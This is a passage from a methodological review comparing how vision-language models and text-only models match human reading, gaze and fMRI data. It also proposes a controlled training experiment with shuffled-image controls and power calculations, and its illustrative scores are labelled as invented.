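For regressive saccades, the VLM did better than its text-only partner in the Qwen2 pair (p = 0.007) and the DeepSeek pair (p = 0.002), but not significantly so in the Mistral pair (p = 0.17). The VLM also did better in a smaller Qwen2 pair (p = 0.02). The differences are reliable but small. In the smaller Qwen2 pair, the VLM's $R^2$ was 0.0015 higher.

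The evidence that full retraining makes attention more human-like while LoRA does not is weaker than it appears from the three p-values. A significant result in one pair and a non-significant result in another don't establish that the pairs differ. When Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with hidden vectors, the VLM's advantage was similar for Qwen2 (0.0016, 95% interval 0.0002 to 0.0029) and Idefics2 (0.0010, 95% interval −0.0009 to 0.0029), and larger for DeepSeek-VL (0.0033).

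### Testing for equal agreement

Across the whole cortex, the VLMs and text-only models predicted fMRI responses about equally well. Wu and colleagues used an equivalence test to show this, because a nonsignificant difference in an ordinary test could also result from having too few readers. They first chose a difference small enough to ignore, 0.01 on Fisher's $z$ scale, which for small correlations is nearly the same as 0.01 in the correlation itself. They then ran two one-sided tests, one against a difference of −0.01 or lower and one against 0.01 or higher. If both tests are significant, the two models count as equivalent.

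Suppose a hypothetical study estimates a difference of 0.001 between models, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.022. The difference isn't significant, but the models could still differ by 0.02, so the result doesn't show that they are equivalent. The actual intervals were much narrower.

| Pair | VLM minus text-only model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | −0.0006 | −0.0033 to 0.0022 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0005 | −0.0021 to 0.0031 |
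| Mistral and Idefics2 | 0.0014 | −0.0011 to 0.0038 |

All three intervals lie well inside the limits, and the pairs also passed with a stricter limit of 0.005. Wu and colleagues did not register the limit before the study, but given this stricter test, the outcome probably did not depend on their choosing a convenient one. They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For Qwen2, the data were about six times as probable under the hypothesis of no difference as under their alternative. For Idefics2, the figure was 3.6, and it fell to 2.7 when they changed their assumptions about how large a difference might be.

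Whether 0.01 is negligible depends on how well the models predict brain activity. It would be a twentieth of an average correlation of 0.20, but a third of a correlation of 0.03. An average over the cortex can also hide differences between regions or between sentences.

### Sentences about visible things

If learning from images affects how a model processes language, we might expect the largest effect on sentences about things we can see. Wu and colleagues scored sentences for visual strength using the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, which are human ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each sense. A sentence's visual strength is the average vision rating of its content words. They could score 143 of the 148 sentences.

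For each reader, sentence and point on the cortex, they subtracted the text-only model's fMRI score from the VLM's. They then fitted

$$D_s=\alpha+\beta V_s+\gamma L_s+\varepsilon_s$$

where $D_s$ is the difference for sentence $s$, $V_s$ is its visual strength in standard deviations, $L_s$ is the number of word pairs it contributes and $\varepsilon_s$ is what remains unexplained. A positive $\beta$ means that the VLM gains on its partner as sentences become more visual.

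The average slope was 0.0017 for Qwen2 and 0.0025 for DeepSeek, both significantly above zero. For Idefics2 it was −0.0006, not significantly different from zero. Here Wu and colleagues compared the pairs directly, and the Qwen2 and DeepSeek slopes were both significantly larger than the Idefics2 slope. In the smaller Qwen2 pair, the slope was positive but not significant.

They also compared the most and least visual fifth of the sentences in each article. The table gives the VLM's advantage in each group.

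| Pair | Least visual sentences | Most visual sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | −0.0014 | 0.0030 |
| DeepSeek | −0.0025 | 0.0022 |
| Mistral and Idefics2 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 |

Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL did slightly worse than their partners on the least visual sentences and slightly better on the most visual ones. These differences largely cancel in an average, which helps to explain how a VLM can match its partner overall and still do better on visual sentences.

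But all of these differences are smaller than the 0.01 that the equivalence test treats as negligible, and so is the gap between the most and least visual sentences, which is at most 0.0047. Visual strength explained 2.0% of the variation between sentences in the Qwen2 pair and 2.8% in the DeepSeek pair, after accounting for the article and sentence length. The slopes are evidence that something about the further training selectively affects visual language, but they don't show that VLMs process such sentences much more as people do.

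The measure of visual strength is also crude. It averages ratings of separate words, so "the soil is red" and "the soil is not red" get nearly the same score. Words for visible things also tend to be concrete, so the slope could reflect concreteness in general.

### Why matched pairs still differ in more than images

Qwen2 was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, and Qwen2-VL on about 1.4 trillion more. DeepSeek-VL's base model was trained on 2 trillion, and DeepSeek-VL on about 400 billion more. In both cases, the further training was about a fifth the size of the original. It included text as well as images, in a different mixture from before, and it updated the weights many more times. That much extra training could have altered the attention even without any images. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the differences to the VLMs' whole training history rather than to images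 alone.

The results for visual sentences don't separate the effect of the photographs from that of the captions, because captions are full of words for visible things. A model trained on the captions alone would also have more examples of "red", "round" and "behind", so its agreement with readers might rise for the same sentences.

Attention sinks are another possible cause. DeepSeek-VL put much less weight on the first word than its base model did, and sinks depend on training settings as well as data. With less weight on the first word, the remaining weights may vary more and so help the regression. But the hidden vectors showed a similar advantage for the VLM, so a weaker sink can't easily explain the whole advantage.

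Idefics2 was trained on about 1.5 billion images, yet it showed no significant gain in predicting saccades and no growing advantage on visual sentences. This is some evidence that training on many images is not enough to produce a measurable change. LoRA may have kept the language model too close to its original state, or the gains in the other pairs may come more from the extra text than from the images.

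Earlier studies also disagree about whether VLMs match brain responses better than text-only models do. Wu and colleagues cite one by Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), in which VLMs generally matched responses to single concept words better, especially when the word came with a picture. When the words came only in sentences, that study found no significant difference between Idefics2, a VLM, and Mistral, a text-only model. In another study, Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) found that text-only models matched brain responses at least as well as VLMs trained to match images with texts.

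## An experiment to separate the effects of corpus and images

Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL differ in photographs, captions and over a trillion tokens of training, so comparing the finished models can't separate the effects of these differences. Researchers would have to train the models themselves and change one thing at a time. The design below is a proposal, and all of its agreement scores are invented. It trains one architecture on two corpora, each under three conditions: text only, text with matching images, and text with shuffled images. This is called a factorial design because it combines every corpus with every condition, and the six combinations are called cells.

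### Training data and architecture

One corpus is general web text and the other is speech to young children. They differ in vocabulary, sentence length and repetition, and a model may learn different things from each. In *Learning from Child-Directed Speech in Two-Language Scenarios* (2026), training on Wikipedia gave better results on semantic tasks, while child-directed speech gave better results on grammar in models that learned a single language. However, *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that training only on child-directed speech helps mainly on very specific tests, with inconsistent results.

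It is hard to find images for the speech. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), the call for a competition in training models on small amounts of text, lists 29 million words of child-directed speech with no images. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used video from cameras on the heads of three children, which yielded 266,000 automatically transcribed utterances with matching frames. At an assumed five words each, that is about 1.3 million words. (They kept everything the microphone picked up, including the children's own speech and conversations between adults.)

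A workable compromise is to give each corpus 25 million words without images and 1.3 million words with them. The illustrated part of the web corpus could come from Conceptual Captions, one of the captioned-image collections that *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) uses. Each pass through the data would include the illustrated part five times, so about a fifth of the words would come with an image. Ten passes would total about 315 million words, or roughly 400 million tokens.

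The language model could be the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, and have separate cross-attention layers for the image, as in Flamingo. With separate layers, the image can't take attention weight away from the words and so create a difference between the cells.

Every model receives a placeholder when its text has no image. *Visual Grounding Strategies for Text-Only Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses a single learned vector as the placeholder, and we could repeat this vector to fill all the image positions, which would keep the computation equal. The text-only models receive the placeholder throughout training and the others receive it with four-fifths of their text, so all of them will have trained on this kind of input before a later test on text alone.

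All six cells use the same tokenizer, trained on an equal mixture of the two corpora, and the same passage length, batch size and number of updates. They also use the same frozen image encoder, trained on both sets of images without any text. An encoder such as CLIP's would be unsuitable because it was trained with captions and would carry some of their meaning into the condition with shuffled images.

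Before the main experiment, a pilot should test whether the models develop attention heads that follow grammar. In BERT, these heads appeared only after more than two billion tokens, so 400 million may be too few. If so, the models in every cell need longer training.

### Why the images need shuffling

Images can teach a model about the world, but adding them could also improve the model even if they had nothing to do with the text. They give the cross-attention layers varied input to train on, and this input may act as noise that prevents overfitting. Comparing text-only models with models trained on matching images cannot separate these two effects from the effect of the images' content.

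In the shuffled condition, the model gets the same sentences and the same images but in the wrong pairs. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used such a control with 61 hours of one child's recordings. The network had to pick which of four pictures matched a word. It was right 61.6% of the time after training on the true pairs and 26.7% after training on shuffled pairs, while guessing would give 25%. The same test would check the training in this experiment. If the models trained with matching images can't beat the shuffled ones, they have learned little from the images, and their attention scores can't show what effect images have.

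Another possible control is to replace the photographs with white noise, as Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023) did in *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* But this removes both the photographs and their match with the text, so a difference could come from losing either.

*When to Unpair* (2026) describes a way to shuffle image labels in which each item gets a copy of the label from another item chosen at random. This repeats some labels and omits others. Used on a large set of images, the same method would leave out about 37% of them. A derangement avoids this problem by reordering the images so that each one appears exactly once and none stays with its own text.

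Each frame of the head-camera video should move to a different recording, which a derangement alone doesn't guarantee. Vong and Lake point out that a child's view changes slowly, so a frame from ten seconds later may still show the cup that the parent is talking about. Some accidental matches will remain, and it is better to count them than to remove them all, because the model could then learn that the picture never shows what the text mentions. The shuffled pairs should also stay the same from one pass to the next, because a model with matching images can memorise its pairs and the control model should be able to do the same.

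### A worked example

Suppose the models get the following average agreement scores when tested on text alone.

| Corpus | Text only | Matching images | Shuffled images | Matching minus text only | Matching minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (web text) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| B (child-directed speech) | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

For corpus A, adding matching images raises the score by 0.06, but shuffled images raise it by 0.04, so the content of the images adds 0.02. For corpus B, image content adds 0.06. The difference, 0.04, is the interaction between corpus and image content. Without the shuffled condition, we would have compared the total gains of 0.06 and 0.09 and thought that images helped about as much with web text as with child-directed speech.

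The effect of the corpus also depends on the condition. It is 0.02 for text only, 0.05 with matching images and 0.01 with shuffled images.

To estimate these effects with their uncertainty, we can use a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between people, between test items and between trained networks. Let $y_{pir}$ be the agreement between person $p$ and network $r$ on item $i$:

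$$y_{pir}=\beta_0+\beta_1B+\beta_2M+\beta_3T+\beta_4BM+\beta_5BT+u_p+v_i+q_{pi}+w_r+\varepsilon_{pir}$$

$B$ is 1 for corpus B and 0 for corpus A. $M$ is 1 for matching images and $T$ is 1 for text only, so shuffled images are the reference. The invented scores give $\beta_0=0.24$, $\beta_1=0.01$, $\beta_2=0.02$, $\beta_3=-0.04$, $\beta_4=0.04$ and $\beta_5=0.01$. The content of the images adds $\beta_2$ to the score in corpus A and $\beta_2+\beta_4$ in corpus B, so $\beta_4$ is the interaction between corpus and image content.

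The terms $u_p$, $v_i$ and $w_r$ allow some people, items and networks to score higher than others. The term $q_{pi}$ is necessary because every network faces the same data from a given person on a given item, so noise in those data affects all the scores together. The effects themselves may also vary between people and items. In the R package lme4, which Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) use in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, the full model is:

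`agreement ~ corpus * images + (corpus * images | person) + (corpus * images | item) + (1 | person:item) + (1 | network)`

Christian and colleagues' mixed model didn't include the last term, because they trained only one network for each combination of encoder and decoder. Their estimate for the decoder had a very large z-value (−107), but this measures certainty only about those four networks and doesn't account for how much the result might change if someone trained them again.

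### Sentences whose meaning changes

Agreement on ordinary sentences may come from word length, frequency or position. The test sentences should therefore come in pairs that differ in meaning while these properties stay the same:

- The bear gave the duck a hug because he was kind.
- The bear gave the duck a hug because he was hurt.

The last word has four letters in both sentences, and so do "bear" and "duck". In the first sentence the last word describes the bear, and in the second, most readers will take it to describe the duck. Raters see the last word highlighted and rate from 0 to 100 how much each earlier word matters for understanding it. From the models, we take the attention from the last word to each earlier word, because the causal mask prevents earlier words from attending to the last one.

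| | Ending in "kind" | Ending in "hurt" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on "bear" | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Attention on "duck" | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Rating of "bear" | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Rating of "duck" | 35 | 75 | −40 |

The score for a pair is the correlation, over all the shared words, between the change in attention and the change in ratings. A head that always attends to the second word has a change of zero, so this preference doesn't raise its score. The shared words have the same length, frequency and position in both sentences, so these properties can't explain why the ratings and the weights change together.

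A head might still attend to "duck" after "hurt" just because the two words often occur together. Half of the raters therefore get versions with the animals swapped ("The duck gave the bear a hug ..."). If the weight depends on the sentence's meaning, it should move to "bear".

All the words must be common in both corpora. Zorro, a test for models trained on child-directed speech, has a limited vocabulary for a similar reason. The two final words also need similar frequencies in each corpus and, as far as possible, similar surprisal. The remaining difference should be entered as a baseline. Half of the pairs should depend on something visible, such as size, and half on something that can't be seen, such as kindness, because the VLMs that Wu and colleagues tested did slightly better on visual sentences.

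### Scenes without the object

The models trained with images also need a test with images. Each photograph has two search instructions and, as in Zhang's stricter test, does not contain the object people search for. For instance, in a kitchen with no cup or shoe, people might check the table for a cup and the floor for a shoe. The score is again based on changes between the two searches, so a preference for the centre or for edges cancels out as long as it is the same in both.

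Because small models won't follow instructions to search, we give them the photograph with a question such as "Where is the cup?" or "Where is the shoe?" and measure the cross-attention from the object's name. They may fail even at this, so some scenes should contain the object to make the test easier. Half of the photographs should come from children's homes and half from the web, because each model will be more familiar with one kind.

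The text-only models have never seen an image, so this test covers four of the six cells.

### Human data and decisions made in advance

The experiment needs three human measures for the same items. For the sentences, one group rates the words, another reads while an eye tracker records their gaze, and linguists annotate the relations between the words. For the scenes, people search for an object while the eye tracker records their gaze, raters mark how likely the object is to be in each region, and annotators outline plausible places for it, such as the table. Raters and readers should be different people, since rating a sentence could change how someone reads it. Each person sees both versions of a pair, at least a week apart.

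Sentence ratings should be the main outcome, because readers often skip words that matter. If agreement rises for gaze but not for ratings, the models may have become better at predicting reading effort rather than meaning.

Researchers should register the analysis before they collect the main data. They choose heads using 40 separate pairs, and the amount of smoothing for the scenes using separate photographs. They must choose heads separately for each network, because heads in the same position in different networks have no particular relation to each other. The selection rule must be the same for every network, for instance taking the five heads that best match the ratings. A neutral rule for smoothing is to use the amount of blur at which people agree best with one another.

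The registered plan also states how to treat attention sinks and which baselines to use for words and images. It should include untrained networks, with heads selected in the same way.

### Removing the best-matching heads

To test whether a network uses the attention heads that match people, we need a task that depends on the meaning of the pairs. After each sentence, we give the model "The one who was kind was the" or "The one who was hurt was the", and it should assign the correct animal a higher probability than the other. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

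We then replace the outputs of the five selected heads with their averages over unrelated text, and do the same with 100 random sets of five heads from the same layers. Matching the layers avoids a problem in the main experiment by Pinier and colleagues. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 65% when we replace the selected heads' outputs, and to 77% when we replace those of random heads. The selected heads then account for a drop 12 points larger than that from random heads. If replacing their outputs also makes the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, the selected heads probably do something more general than linking "kind" to "bear".

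The test needs some easier items, such as choosing between "the roses grow" and "the roses grows", because a network that answers at chance can't show a drop in accuracy.

### How many networks, people and items

Two networks trained the same way can differ a lot if they start from different random seeds. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares BERT models that differ only in their seed. Two of them differed by 0.203 on a measure of gender bias (p = 0.009). A researcher with one network per condition could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the training data.

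Some effects vary much more between seeds than others. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a training method improved the average score on a range of tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with three seeds. Its effect on BLiMP, the test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to 0.9, so a single run could have shown either a gain or a loss.

Starting all six cells from the same initial weights probably won't reduce this variation much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of small models' loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. Varying either one therefore produced almost as much variation as varying both.

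If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between networks of one cell, the number of seeds per cell needed to detect a difference $\delta$ is about

$$n=k\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of cells in the comparison. The factor 2.8 gives a power of 80% at the usual 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real. To show that a difference is smaller than $\delta$, when it is in fact zero, the factor is about 2.93. The table assumes that $\sigma$ is 0.02.

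| Aim | Cells compared | $\delta$ | Seeds per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the interaction in the worked example | 4 | 0.04 | 8 |
| Detect the effect of image content in corpus A | 2 | 0.02 | 16 |
| Show that image content adds less than 0.02 in one corpus | 2 | 0.02 | 18 |
| Detect an interaction half as large | 4 | 0.02 | 32 |

These are minimum numbers, because the formula leaves out noise from people and items. Three seeds, the number used in both studies of children's recordings, would be far too few here. Twenty seeds per cell would make 120 networks. Training a network of this size takes about $3\times10^{17}$ operations, by the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly an hour on a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second, so the extra networks are cheap compared with recruiting people.

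Adding networks can't make up for having too few people or items, because every network is compared with the same human data. For reaction-time experiments, Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people each responding to 40 words per condition. In their data, where the effect was 16 milliseconds, 40 people and 40 words in total gave an average power of only 41%. They also warn that when there are very few items, the number of people needed can become infinite, because the result may depend on those particular items.

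Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, says a study needs 100, 200 or even more participants if it involves an interaction or compares groups. The proposed experiment scores every person against all six cells, so it doesn't need separate groups, but its main question is about an interaction. A reasonable starting point is 100 raters, 60 readers and 120 sentence pairs, in addition to the 40 pairs used to choose heads. This gives 12,000 person-by-pair scores for each network from the ratings and 7,200 from the gaze data.

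The final sample sizes should come from simulation. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021) explain in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* how to generate many artificial data sets with an assumed effect, fit the mixed model to each, and count how often the effect is significant. One of their examples starts from a reading study with 48 people and 120 sentences. They caution that published effects are often too large, and reduce theirs by 15% to show how to plan for a smaller one. For the proposed experiment, a pilot with five seeds per cell and about 20 people could supply the variances, but the pilot data would then have to stay out of the main analysis.

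Effect sizes from other papers are a poor guide unless the number of items is similar. Brysbaert and Stevens got a standardised effect of 0.19 when they averaged each person's responses over 20 words and 0.87 when they averaged over 420, although the underlying effect was the same.

### Possible results

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Matching images beat shuffled ones equally in both corpora | The content of images makes attention to text more human-like, whichever corpus the model learns from |
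| Matching images beat shuffled ones mainly in one corpus | The benefit depends on the corpus, or on how well its images fit the text |
| Matching and shuffled images do equally well, and both beat text only | Training with image input helps, but the content of the images doesn't |
| Matching images equal text only, and shuffled images do worse | Wrong images do harm, and there is no evidence that right ones help |
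| The corpora differ, but the image conditions don't | The text matters and the images don't, at this scale |
| Matching images help on scenes but not on sentences | The model links words to places in a picture, but this doesn't change how it attends to text |
| Agreement rises, but removing the matching heads does no more damage than removing random ones | Attention looks more human-like, but the model doesn't depend on the heads that match |
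| All six cells are equivalent | Neither factor changes agreement by a relevant amount in small models with this architecture |

An interaction between corpus and images would need further work, because it could arise from differences in how well the words match the pictures. Vong and Lake's networks chose the right picture 51% and 49% of the time for two of the children but only 43% for the third. After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suspected that the third child's parents often talked about things that weren't in view. Captions in the web corpus describe their pictures more directly than most speech at home describes what is in view. Researchers should therefore have people rate how well a sample of pairs match in each corpus, then repeat the experiment with subsets whose pairs match equally well.

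If the experiment finds a corpus effect, it won't show which property of the corpus caused it. Child-directed speech is repetitive, and repetition alone can change how induction heads develop. A follow-up could compare models trained on web texts with different amounts of repetition.

A null result is quite possible. In *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, Amariucai and Warstadt (2024) varied the amounts of text and images separately and found that images neither harmed language performance nor consistently helped it. In Kuribayashi and Baldwin's study, images didn't help models trained on natural captions learn that a verb agrees with its subject rather than the nearest noun. Images did help when the captions described simple coloured shapes and the pictures contained only those shapes.

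That contrast suggests adding a small corpus of such shapes and captions to the experiment. If matching images change attention there but not in the natural corpora, the architecture can learn from images and the natural pairs are probably too noisy. If they have no effect even there, the model or the measure of agreement may be unsuitable. A null result also has to pass an equivalence test with a preregistered limit, such as 0.02.

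### A cheaper version

Researchers who can't train 120 networks could run the new sentence pairs through released models, such as the three model pairs that Wu and colleagues compared. They would use the same ratings, gaze data and head removal, but would need no training or images. This would clearly improve on existing comparisons, because the sentences control for length, frequency and position. The MultiBERTs could also provide a first estimate of how much agreement varies between seeds, though in a different architecture.

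But nobody has released a copy of Qwen2-VL trained on shuffled images, so this version can't isolate the effect of the images' content. Each pair also provides only one network of each kind, so from three pairs we would learn about those six models but very little about what would happen if their developers trained them again. Nor could we isolate the effect of the corpus, since the pairs differ in developer and design as well as data.

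For somewhat more money, researchers could take one released language model and continue its training in three ways: on captions alone, on captions with matching images, and on captions with shuffled images, using several seeds for each. This would isolate the effect of the images' content, but only on a model that has already learned from trillions of words. The effect might be smaller than in a model trained on words and images together from the start.
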